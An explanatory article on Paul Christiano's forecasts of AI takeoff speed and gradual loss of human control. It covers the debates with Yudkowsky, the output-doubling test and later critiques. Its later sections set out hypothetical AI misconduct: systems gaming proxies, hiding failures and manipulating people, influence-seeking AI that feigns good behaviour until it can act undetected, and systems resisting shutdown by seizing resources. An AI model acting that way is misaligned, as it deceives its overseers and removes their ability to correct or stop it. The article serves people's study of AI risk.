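# Paul Christiano's forecast of a gradual AI takeover of the economy and of human control

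## What Christiano forecast, and what he meant by "slow"

Paul Christiano researches AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. According to the OpenAI Foundation, whose board he joined in September 2026, he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He helped develop the now standard method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. He also founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and by April 2024 he was head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models (NIST's official profile, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, 2024).

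Before his years in government, Christiano wrote two essays about how powerful AI would arrive. "Takeoff speeds", from February 2018, is about whether AI will transform the economy before anyone builds a system far beyond human ability, or only afterwards. In *What failure looks like* (2019), he assumes that nobody has solved intent alignment, his name for getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants, and describes the catastrophe he thought would follow. Across the two essays, he forecast that AI would take over more and more of the world's work over several years, and that people could lose control of their own institutions in the process. His timetable has since shortened a great deal. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he gave roughly a one-in-three chance that AI will be much better than people at almost everything within a year if developers do not slow down.

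### The quarrel over takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to having an overwhelming one. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly all the mental work that people can do, arrives during this period, followed by superintelligence, which is AI much better than people at almost everything. Christiano and his opponents agreed that such systems were possible but disagreed about what would happen in the years before them.

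In a fast takeoff, one breakthrough system far outclasses all earlier AI, however useful, and whoever builds it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else. Christiano wrote in 2018 that people who expect this imagine AGI arriving in a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody is about to win. He instead imagined it arriving in a world where "everything is already going crazy", because weaker systems had remade the economy.

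Christiano described the difference between the fast and slow scenarios in terms of economic growth. World output, the total value of goods and services produced in a year, has lately grown by around 3% a year. In the fast scenario as he described it, growth jumps from 3% to 3,000% a year without passing through 30%. At 3,000%, output doubles about every ten weeks. In his own scenario, growth does pass through 30%, a rate at which output doubles in a little over two and a half years. He argued that AI powerful enough to increase output by half in a year will come before AI powerful enough to double it, and he expected the gap between the two to last years, as opposed to months or decades. His reasons come down to the idea that a slightly worse version of a technology usually comes first and is usually worth a lot.

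Christiano used economic output to gauge AI's impact. He expected AI's other large effects, including military advantage, to move with growth, though he did not think growth was the most important effect.

### Why "slow" is a poor word for it

Christiano called his view "slow takeoff", a name that has caused confusion. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Christiano's slow takeoff would take years, so it is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

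The larger confusion is between how gradual takeoff is and when it happens. Christiano argued that slow takeoff means AI changes the world *sooner*, since systems short of superintelligence already matter. Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, added that if AI progress is smooth, people use each generation of AI to build the next, so the whole process may well finish earlier than if nobody seriously applied AI to AI research until near the end. Raemon had long assumed that "slow" meant "takes longer", worried that policymakers would make the same mistake, and proposed "smooth" and "sharp" instead.

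Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a gradual takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous, but which nobody should want to ski down. Tom Davidson, the researcher whose model the article discusses, predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do a fifth of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. People have also called that a slow takeoff.

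Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the fast view, objected to the "sooner" framing. He commented on the 2018 essay passage by passage before debating Christiano, and the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) includes both the comments and the debate. Yudkowsky called the phrasing disingenuous because people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later, counting from today. The effects come "sooner" only when counted back from superintelligence, and the two camps also disagree about when superintelligence will arrive. He has a point about the wording, since Christiano did hold longer timelines as well as expecting a smoother curve, and the word "sooner" doesn't specify which date the effects are measured from. But the two men did expect different things of the last few years before superintelligence.

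### The doubling test

To make the disagreement checkable, Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He added that an eight-year doubling should likewise come before any two-year doubling.

If output doubles in *n* years at a steady annual growth rate *g*, then (1 + *g*)ⁿ = 2, so *g* = 2^(1/*n*) − 1.

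| Steady growth per year | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| 3% | about 23 years |
| 9% | 8 years |
| 19% | 4 years |
| 41% | 2 years |
| 100% | 1 year |

So Christiano forecasts that the world economy will grow by an average of about 19% or more a year for four years before it first grows by 100% in a single year. Both figures are far above modern growth rates, and even this "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change in recorded history.

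*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out a defect in the test. The world can fail it even if AI develops at an even pace, because AI starts as a small part of the economy and barely affects total output until it makes up most of it. As an invented example, suppose that AI accounts for 0.3% of world output, that its output has been multiplying by five every year, and that the rest of the economy grows at 3%. World output then grows by about 4% in the first year, 9% in the second, 29% in the third and 105% in the fourth. Over the four years before that last one, it rises by only about half. The world therefore fails the test and counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI's growth rate never changed. If AI's output had tripled each year instead, the same world would have passed. Because the test responds to steep growth as well as to jumps, failing it would not by itself prove that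 a breakthrough system had appeared suddenly.

Yudkowsky objected instead that the test did not describe what he believed. He mostly expected growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone, with no year of 3,000% growth. If converting the solar system into something else over a few days counted as the first one-year doubling, he was willing to predict that no four-year doubling would come before it. In the same exchange, Christiano suggested a lower bar, a single year of 10% world growth before any catastrophe, and called that very likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be hard to reach because regulation and bureaucracy would keep AI out of most of the economy. But he allowed that 10% growth plainly due to AI would look like the beginning of what Christiano had predicted.

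### Has the economy ever taken off "fast"?

A fast takeoff by this standard is harder to dismiss because something like it has happened before. In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), AI Impacts applied Christiano's ratio to earlier periods of slower growth. It searched estimates of world output since prehistory for any period in which output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled in four times as many.

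The search found two apparent cases. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4,000 and 3,000 BC, having never before doubled in four thousand years or less. It also doubled in the six thousand years between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, with no sign of an earlier doubling within twenty-four thousand years. That period includes the beginning of farming, which AI Impacts dates to around 9,000 BC. The three centuries after 1300 narrowly fail to qualify, and in any case they followed two centuries of decline. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify because growth sped up too gradually.

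The two prehistoric cases are weak evidence. The figures come mostly from a single dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, and the records before 4,000 BC are so sparse that AI Impacts had to rely on extrapolation to argue that they weren't missing an earlier doubling. For the early millennia, such series are largely estimates of population multiplied by a roughly constant income per head. Christiano had believed that crossing his threshold would break any plausible historical precedent. When another participant in a 2021 discussion pointed out these two cases, he conceded that he had been wrong, but said that he doubted the numbers and expected later revisions to soften them. The cases still count modestly against him, because the change in human history that most resembles the arrival of a new kind of worker may also be the one that broke the pattern.

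### How sure he was

Christiano's gradual forecast included an intelligence explosion, a rapid growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI. He wrote in 2018 that one seemed very likely to him, and he thought it would start from a pace that people could observe. In the debate with Yudkowsky, he described AI making all of AI research go twice as fast, after which doubling the speed again might take another six months, then three months, and so on. He estimated that when AI's output first matched that of human workers, AI would need about a year to become twice as useful, while the fast view implied weeks.

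Christiano was not certain that takeoff would be slow. In 2021 he put about 30% on a fast takeoff by his own test, and 10 to 20% on the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky had in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports nearly the same figure for a fast takeoff, about one in three, which surprised its author, who had thought of Christiano as the leading advocate of the gradual view. Christiano also gave odds of 10 to 20% to several other strange outcomes, including one in which a single dominant power halts economic growth before output doubles in four years. He thought a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what the AI could do, and then one day became willing.

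The scenario in the 2019 essay *What failure looks like* depends on AI being widely used across the economy, which Christiano said becomes less likely the faster takeoff is. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected something closer to the stereotype he was arguing against, in which a powerful machine surprises its makers. He thought the underlying problems would then be much the same but would play out inside an AI lab. He considered speed a risk factor, but said he would be scared even with several years to prepare.

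### Smooth growth does not mean gradual loss

The forecast makes two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that AI systems will improve and become more economically important along a fairly smooth curve. The second is that people will lose control gradually, with no single moment of defeat. Christiano defined the first claim so that it could be proved wrong, and he gave it a probability. He was much less specific about the second, and warned that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely".

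Christiano expected only part of the loss of human control to be gradual. In the first part of his 2019 essay, institutions slip out of human control so slowly that people may never agree that anything has gone wrong. In the second part, which describes a worse outcome, AI systems that have spent years making themselves useful stop cooperating, and people lose control entirely in what he called a "rapid phase transition". All of this can happen while AI's abilities grow smoothly. Christiano said in 2021 that his prediction of fairly steady improvement in AI performance did not imply that AI was safe or that the danger would build up gradually.

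Yudkowsky, who argued against Christiano, gave perhaps the clearest illustration of how gradual progress in ability can lead to a sudden act. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to do nothing suspicious, because they would catch it, but an AI that can hide everything does not. The second AI may be only slightly more capable than the first, whose operators would have seen nothing but good behaviour. If that is right, years of steady, well-measured progress would be evidence for Christiano's first claim, but no assurance that people would see the loss of control coming.

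## Why he expected AI to overtake human labour over years

Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff has two premises. The first is that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so somebody usually builds it first. The second is that an AI slightly worse than AGI would affect economic growth and military strength almost as much as AGI itself. If both premises hold, weaker systems will already have transformed the world by the time AGI arrives.

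Christiano's argument depends on investors' greed. He reasoned that if a company could raise enough money to train an AI able to take over the world, somebody could have raised half as much six months earlier to train an AI that would merely transform the world, and then collected six months of enormous profits. Investors would therefore fund the intermediate steps. In the 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he said he is surprised when research produces something worth far more than the research cost, though a tenfold return in a hand-picked case would not surprise him.

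He admitted exceptions, the biggest of which is nuclear weapons. A chain reaction either sustains itself or dies out, and no slightly weaker atomic bomb came before the first one. Christiano wrote that he would be largely persuaded of a fast takeoff by arguments anywhere near as strong as those for expecting a jump in nuclear weapons, but he found none.

Yudkowsky mostly attacked the second premise, arguing that a precursor with 95% of the technology often has nowhere near 10% of the impact. Nobody ran a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used nearly all of its ideas and handled a tenth of its transactions, and the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not just slightly slower aeroplanes. Christiano answered that he had no strong view about how much of the technology earlier systems would contain, and that his claim was about what they could do. If an AI can improve itself explosively,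 or "foom", in a day, then "there was a system years earlier that could foom in a month", and the earlier system would have done so first. This claim is clearer than the original premise, but it assumes that ability grows in small steps, which does not seem to have happened in human evolution.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Christiano considered the comparison between humans and chimpanzees the best argument against his forecast. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains, and the two lines separated a few million years ago, yet only humans build nuclear plants. Astral Codex Ten points out that the step from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees involved a similar increase in neurons but changed very little. If AI follows the same pattern, the last system before AGI will be like a chimpanzee, with little economic value, and takeoff will be fast.

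Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for usefulness. Chimpanzees do not survive by inventing tools, doing science or passing knowledge down the generations, so there was no selection pressure to improve those abilities. Evolution also does not select traits for their benefit to distant descendants, and it acts mainly on individuals, whereas the great advantage of human intelligence goes to groups. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at technology could therefore fail to appear for a very long time. Companies building AI, by contrast, try to make it useful at every stage. Astral Codex Ten compares evolution to a firm that designs brilliant products for years without a sales department, then opens one and sells millions overnight, whereas a firm that cared about profit would have opened it at the start.

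Christiano added that the more plausible his explanation was before considering humans, the less their sudden rise supports the view that intelligence inherently improves in jumps. Suppose someone initially thinks that, even if intelligence normally improves smoothly, there is a one-in-three chance that evolution would neglect these abilities and then develop them suddenly. The human case can then multiply the odds in favour of inherent jumps by at most three.

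Yudkowsky thought this overlooked evidence from humans that small changes can unlock a huge range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. Evolution made humans by adding a fairly small number of genes to something like a chimpanzee, and brains selected for chipping handaxes turned out to be able to design spacecraft. He thought AI developers might come across a similar change before weaker systems had spread through the economy. He granted that selecting for generality should change the shape of the curve, but saw no reason why it should produce the particular curve that Christiano needed.

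Richard Ngo, the AI researcher who had asked Yudkowsky to respond to the essay, examined Christiano's reply more closely in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture (the ability to learn from others and build on what they know). He gave a 45% probability to Christiano's kind of explanation, that evolution did not select for culture directly. But he gave 40% to the possibility that advanced culture isn't much use until a species is already clever and sociable, and 15% to its being too complex for such species to acquire.

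The 40% explanation would weaken Christiano's case, because it would mean that the usefulness of culture rises abruptly no matter how strongly anyone selects for it. Ngo gives the example of copying a skill. If each learner copies it correctly 90% of the time, it passes through about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95%, it passes through about twenty. A small improvement in accuracy doubles how long knowledge lasts, and so how much of it can accumulate.

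Ngo also doubted that AI developers would avoid evolution's oversights. He put only a 30% probability on people continually pursuing every simple but powerful improvement, and recalled how the field dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons*. If computing power keeps growing while researchers overlook an idea, the idea may cause a bigger jump when somebody tries it. Developers may also be unable to specify the abilities they want, so they might train AI on whatever tasks are easiest to measure and hope that the skills carry over, which is close to what evolution did.

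In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah objected that Christiano's point was that evolution wasn't selecting for culture, not that it was a poor optimiser. Shah gave the example of a physics student who neglects abstract algebra for years and then learns it very quickly, which doesn't show that learning algebra happens in jumps. Shah argued that to show the comparison fails, Ngo would have to show that people won't select for intelligence. Ngo replied with a thought experiment in which breeders select monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expected much smoother progress than in the human case, and Ngo was slightly inclined to disagree.

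Shah seems right that what gets selected for matters more than how skilfully the selection is done. Ngo's worry about measurement still stands, since a company can want useful AI and still train it on something else. But as Ngo noted, people can fill the gaps in an AI with uneven skills, so it can earn money without being good at a whole job, whereas an animal has to manage everything itself. That favours Christiano's view, and Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope rejects a related use of the evolution analogy, in which training creates an inner learner that improves far faster than the training process, much as human civilisation advanced far faster than evolution.

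### Other routes to a jump

Christiano doubted that AGI would depend on one missing insight that let its discoverer leap ahead. He said this is historically uncommon and that AI in particular has depended little on single insights. Yudkowsky offered counterexamples, including AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI company DeepMind that broke the previous trend in computer Go. Christiano thought AlphaGo made that jump because a large laboratory had entered a field previously led by single programmers. He expected huge investment to close such gaps before AGI arrived, and said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total research spending jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

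Yudkowsky doubted that investors would fund every approach to AI. His examples were the first aeroplane and the first atomic pile, which were odd prototypes on the edge of much larger fields. Investors could put a trillion dollars into AI and still neglect the approach that mattered. Someone could then spend a billion on it before anyone else had spent a hundred million. This is probably the weakest point in Christiano's case, because his case requires investors to recognise the right approach as well as want the profits.

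A related argument concerns universality, the ability to keep learning without limit given enough time. A small improvement could take an AI across this threshold, from getting stuck to being able, in principle, to learn anything. Christiano expected developers to cross it early by sacrificing speed or low cost, while their systems were still too weak to transform anything. He suspected that people could have built universal AIs in 2018, but that these would have been too slow to be useful. Yudkowsky found an early crossing plausible but asked why years should still pass once somebody gave the system a hundred times more computing power.

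Christiano's reply to the argument about recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI, was that AI will be mediocre at this before it is great at it. Yudkowsky compared the process to a nuclear pile, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next and a tiny difference in design gives an enormous difference in result. If each neutron yields 0.999 new ones on average, almost none remain after ten thousand generations. If each yields 1.001, there are more than twenty thousand times as many as at the start.

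The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction is shaky because, as Astral Codex Ten noted, discoveries don't decay as neutrons do, and people and AI can do research together. As AI improves, each breakthrough needs less human work, and going from a few seconds of it to none makes little difference. Christiano similarly argued that AI should overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do. If the takeover began with AI doubling its ability every ten seconds, AI would have to have contributed almost nothing when its ability was doubling every year.

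AGI might also be much quicker to put to work than earlier AI, which companies have to fit into their existing procedures. Christiano thought systems between the two would take an intermediate amount of time to deploy. Yudkowsky expected law and bureaucracy to cause most of the delay, and remarked that if building houses is illegal, having AIs build them will be illegal too. Christiano answered that factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment left plenty of room for growth, and that it was unlikely every country would refuse to build them.

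Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer who finishes training AGI can immediately run a vast number of copies, 100 million in an example that Astral Codex Ten takes from Davidson. Christiano replied that somebody would already have trained a slightly worse model and run many copies of it. Yudkowsky retorted that evolution produced *Homo erectus* before it produced a human.

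### How even growth in AI would change total output

Fast but steady growth in AI can fail the doubling test, and Christiano sketched a simple model of where the boundary lies. In the model, AI can replace people completely, so total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output then begins when AI output equals human output. The table extends his model, holding human output at 1, and its figures are not Christiano's own.

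| Year | AI output | Total output | AI's share | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 1.012 | 1% | – |
| 1 | 0.037 | 1.037 | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.111 | 1.111 | 10% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.333 | 1.333 | 25% | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | 75% | 100% |
| 6 | 9 | 10 | 90% | 150% |
| 7 | 27 | 28 | 96% | 180% |

AI goes from about 1% of the economy to half of it in four years. Total output grows 1.98-fold over those four years and then doubles in the fifth, so this case narrowly fails the test. He had expected it to pass because he also allowed for growth in human output, which at 3% a year raises the four-year increase to about 2.19-fold.

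The result depends heavily on how fast AI output grows. If AI output multiplies by *g* each year and is *A* times human output, total output doubles over the next year when 1 + *gA* = 2(1 + *A*), or *A* = 1/(*g* − 2). If AI output grows 2.5-fold a year, that one-year doubling starts only once AI produces twice as much as people. Total output has then grown 2.85-fold over the previous four years, which clearly passes the test. If AI output grows fourfold a year, the doubling starts when AI produces half as much as people, and total output has grown only 1.5-fold over the previous four years, which clearly fails. These variants also go beyond Christiano's sketch.

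The sum leaves out bottlenecks and work that only people can do. Christiano thought people and AI would produce more together than they would separately, which would raise output earlier and make takeoff slower. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that AI's difficulty with long tasks would be enough on its own to make takeoff clearly slow by his test. A critic replied that the advantages of full automation are so large that this effect would be negligible. If people slow down a process until the day they leave it, their departure could also cause a burst of growth. Christiano expected people to be adding only modest improvements by then, but Yudkowsky said this poorly described how cars replaced horses.

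Christiano later raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as defined by his own test, from 30% to 40–50%. Nearly all of that was for worlds close to the boundary, like those in this arithmetic. His probability for a truly abrupt jump fell below 10%.

### Whether the economy would give a warning

Yudkowsky expected normal economic growth until the end of the world, only partly because regulators were slow. He also thought the dangerous system would probably be a research prototype, far ahead of anything on sale. Its makers might be able to use the same technology to build a true self-driving car, but the world would end a few years before regulators approved it. An AI that was hiding its abilities from its operators would also add little to output until it acted.

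Christiano argued that if an AI able to end the world could come from nowhere, products earning $100 billion a year should come from nowhere too. According to the transcript by Yudkowsky and Christiano, he concluded that Yudkowsky did not predict such products, because of regulation and general sluggishness, and that this removed most of the ways to test their views early. Christiano guessed that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected spending to reach trillions before the end. He also imagined Google and its peers growing to 10 to 20% of the US economy; Google alone was then about 1%.

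They did find one question they disagreed on, which was whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%, and Christiano at first gave it less than 4%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. This was a limited success for Yudkowsky, because Christiano had said that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic effect.

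The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo accepted that Christiano's scenario was plausible but rejected economic output as the measure to watch. He argued that the important event is the point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, even if nothing visible has happened yet. New AI abilities would cause both this and faster growth, but different abilities might cause each, and after different delays. An AI that needs only to neutralise its opponents may do so before companies have deployed the previous year's inventions.

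Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on the analogy, and said he took seriously an objection Christiano had to it. Christiano still expected growth to speed up first, because AI products would take so little time to develop that companies could deploy them in the months or years before much better versions appeared.

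If Kokotajlo is right, people could forecast growth accurately and still not know how long they had left to act. Larsen goes further in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, listing "fast" and "slow" takeoff among the widely used concepts that he wishes carried less weight in AI safety debates. He gives Christiano's output test as one of several competing definitions.

### Davidson's attempt to put numbers on the transition

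Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, based his three-year forecast on what AI could do, which avoided the problem with measuring output. He counted AI as able to automate a mental task if firms that made the change a priority could profitably complete it within a year.

Davidson estimated how long it would take to get from AI that can do a fifth of all mental work to AI that can do all of it. He compared the extra "effective compute" needed to train the more capable AI with how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute combines raw computing power with the quality of the algorithms, so it grows when developers spend more, chips get cheaper or algorithms improve. His best guess was that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times more, with anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. With human effort alone, he estimated that effective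 compute would grow about 3.2-fold a year on average, so a 10,000-fold increase would take about eight years.

A fuller model with more bottlenecks lengthened this to about twelve years. Letting AI speed up research on chips and software shortened it to five. Davidson then ran the model many times with different assumptions. The median was about three years, with an 80% range from under ten months to over twelve years. He expected superintelligence less than a year after that.

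Davidson's median of three years fits Christiano's view that the transition takes years, but the model is weak evidence that Christiano was right to doubt sudden jumps in ability. Davidson assumed that AI's abilities improve continuously with research effort, which is much of what Yudkowsky disputed, and he ignored delays between developing an AI and deploying it. His model also couldn't predict when an AI would become good at deception. He thought that by the end of those three years, when AI could replace all human mental work, it could very probably also disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to.

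## How people would lose control of institutions run by AI

Davidson's forecast stops at the point where AI could take control of the world. *What failure looks like* explains two ways people might lose that control. The first half covers institutions that use AI to chase measurable targets, and the second covers AI systems that have learned to seek influence.

### Getting what you measure

Christiano argued that trial and error is powerful when a goal is easy to measure over a short time, and much weaker when it isn't. In his example, somebody who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different ways of persuading him and keep whichever works. But helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice requires understanding the question, because no quick result will show whether she would help to create the society he wants. Similarly, it is easier to raise people's reported satisfaction than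 to help them live well.

Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure, because it automates trial and error on a huge scale. Institutions already favour what they can measure. People can still steer them by thinking and arguing about the future they want, but he thought this would become less and less effective against reasoning improved by trial and error.

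People would try to direct the new systems with proxies, measurable stand-ins for what they want. In Christiano's law-enforcement example, the proxies are the number of complaints and how safe people say they feel. At first, the easiest way to improve these figures may well be to prevent crime. But complaints also fall if nobody hears about a crime, or if the victim is afraid to report it. A system that searches widely enough will find such methods and use them if they work better. In Christiano's example, law enforcement ends up hiding its failures, suppressing complaints, and manipulating and coercing citizens. This could happen without any official intending it, and while the figures looked excellent.

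For a while, people would notice the damage and repair it by choosing better proxies and banning particular abuses. As the systems grew more complex, the repairs would become too hard for people to work out by reasoning and would require trial and error, again aimed at something measurable. Eventually, millions of automated systems would work against any large reform that threatened their targets.

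In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano explained why successful repairs could mislead people. He compared an AI to an employee who cares only about good performance reviews. The employee does plenty of useful work but occasionally fakes numbers. A manager who discovers this a week later can start basing reviews on how the work looks after a month, which solves the problem. Extending the period again will solve the next one. But the employee still cares only about the review, and eventually the only deceptions worth attempting are those that people never discover, or discover after losing control of the reviews. Since nobody would have seen such a failure before, Christiano doubted that society would worry about it enough.

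Christiano thought some states might resist and "really put on the brakes", but that they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. They would look even further behind than they were, because appearing prosperous is one of the easily measured goals that AI would be pursuing elsewhere.

People might disagree about whether anything was wrong, partly because they really would be getting richer for a while. The loss of control would resemble familiar problems, such as companies lobbying against the public interest, and educated people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' purposes were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Many others would sense that something was wrong and push for reform, but most of them wouldn't know what to change.

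### Why people could not take the work back

Christiano told Filan that there were two obstacles to abandoning AI workers that served people badly. People would have nothing comparable to use instead, so anyone who gave up AI would lose out to those who kept it. The AI workers could also prevent people from replacing them. He imagined a world of 10 billion people and 100 billion AI systems, each about as capable as a person. If those systems turned out to be working against people, the damage might go far beyond a little embezzlement, because they might already have taken over the machinery people would need to give the work to somebody else.

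By default, Christiano expected AI systems to be running most of the militaries that mattered, leaving people as a small minority that the systems could easily crush. But he usually pictured a less violent loss of control, like that of a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and finds that nothing ever happens. This person can't find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible.

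A quiet, gradual loss of control depends on people not resisting much. Christiano said he expected little real effort to push back in the cases where things went badly, but that if people did fight for control, the result could be violent conflict.

### Systems that seek influence

In the influence-seeking story, developers train AI by searching through a vast number of possible ways for a system to think and act, and keeping those that score well. The search might find a system that seeks to preserve or enlarge its own power, whatever its final goal. If that system understands its situation, it will try to score well, because high scores get it deployed and trusted. Its scores would then look just like those of a system whose goal was to do the job.

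Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce systems that seek influence. He worried because very many goals give a system reason to seek influence, while the goal its developers intend is a narrow target. It partly reassured him that training changes systems a little at a time, so a system might settle on roughly the right goal before it was clever enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. Later, though, making the system slightly more influence-seeking might raise its score as much as making it understand the goal slightly better. On balance, he thought it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to avoid it.

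Influence-seeking AI systems would be hard to remove once established. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem well behaved, then seeming well behaved becomes the best way to gain influence. Any safeguard also has to understand things that the system it guards against does not. If AI systems are smarter than people, the safeguards must be automated, and an AI that polices other AIs may have become influence-seeking in the same way.

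For a long time, little would seem wrong. Influence-seeking systems would earn money for their owners and give sensible advice so that people consulted them more. Occasionally, one would fail badly. An automated company might disappear with its money, or a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources when people caught it misbehaving and tried to shut it down. Christiano saw no clear line between these failures and those of systems pursuing flawed proxies, since it may be impossible to tell from the outside whether a system is pursuing its target too literally or has stopped pursuing it. People might also fix small failures so well that no medium-sized failure ever occurred to alarm them.

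Christiano forecast that society would eventually depend so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many systems fail together. The systems would then have more to gain from controlling what came after a collapse than from continuing to cooperate. He expected the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong first, making the shock worse and exposing other systems to conditions unlike anything in their training. Frightened people would also make mistakes.

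People could also lose control without a visible disaster. Military leaders might give an order one day and find that nobody carries it out. They might panic and try to respond, but they would have to do so through the same institutions.

### What critics made of it

Wei Dai, who writes on AI risk, objected in the comments that AI could go wrong in too many ways for one story to cover most of the danger, and that readers might mistake a vivid story for the whole problem. AI-run economies might, for instance, benefit more from scale because AIs can copy themselves and avoid the problems caused by human disagreement. Christiano replied that he was only describing what would happen if people failed to solve intent alignment. He thought some of Wei Dai's scenarios would make this failure worse and others were separate problems. He wanted to show that there was a danger even if events took a fairly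 ordinary course, so that people couldn't dismiss it just because they didn't expect a fast takeoff or war.

The researcher Carl Shulman thought the essay's wording hid its ending, in which AI systems with bad goals run the world and control its armies, so people can't take power back by force. A *Vox* article had instead presented the essay as a story about human irrelevance and machines that are good at persuasion. Christiano agreed that he had been unclear about the ending, and said he had meant "influence" to include control of the military. He still thought the ignored order was a fair description. He expected people to lose before AI could beat a united humanity in open war, because there are easier ways to lose.

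Considering the proxy story alone, Christiano didn't think killer robots were a near-term concern. He thought developers could probably train AI to avoid any action that would look bad to people watching it on video. When things went wrong, the videos would still look fine, because by then the problems would involve facts too complicated for people to follow. Shulman noted that Christiano had elsewhere described AI tampering with the cameras. Christiano replied that he expected people to solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. If they failed, he thought they would most likely still have prevented such blatant failures for a long time.

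In the same exchange, Christiano said the essay had been misleading about time. He expected AI that could cause a catastrophe to arrive only shortly before the pace of change exploded. Even in a gradual takeover, then, the period in which people could still change the outcome might look very short from outside. An AI takeover by force might follow the loss of control by roughly a year.

The drift of proxies away from what people want may not be an existential risk, meaning a threat of extinction or of something comparably permanent. People have always chased bad measures and have often corrected them. One commenter asked why AI should make this worse, and Christiano replied that current machine learning is especially good at goals that are easy to measure, though AI in general needn't be. Another commenter expected people to use AI to improve their own reasoning. Shulman argued that a partial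 loss of control would not last. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly everything.

Christiano later wrote that the damage would become permanent mainly through AI systems seeking power against people's wishes. This is a significant concession, because the proxy story alone explains how people could become confused and weak, but not why they could never recover. The influence-seeking story, which ends suddenly, is needed to explain that.

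A commenter on Christiano's influence-seeking story argued that the AI systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose in a collapse, so they should police one another. The commenter added that people would be just as helpless if every world leader launched a coup on the same day, yet nobody expects that. Wei Dai replied that such revolts can happen without much coordination, as when many Chinese commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century. The commenter thought the likelihood of a joint revolt would depend on whether each system was about as powerful as a company, which would make it difficult, or as a country, which would make it fairly easy. Christiano's essay doesn't settle how powerful each system would be, or say which systems would have to fail before recovery became impossible.

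### Losing control when no AI seeks power

Both of Christiano's stories start from a failure to solve intent alignment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control even if every AI system did the job it was given.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the fact that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. Wages have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders. This dependence may do more to keep institutions in line than visible checks such as voting and boycotts, but it is easy to overlook because it has never disappeared. AI that replaces workers, officials and soldiers would remove it. States that rely on oil revenue already tend to be less accountable to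 their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar of a state that relies on taxes from AI companies.

Competition would cause the loss of control that Christiano attributes to influence-seeking. Companies that insist on close human supervision lose business to companies that don't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Solving a problem in one area can also reduce people's influence in another. If the government shares out the wealth that AI produces, people come to depend on the government just as it stops depending on them. They might stay comfortable but lose any say over what the economy is for. In a worse outcome, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities.

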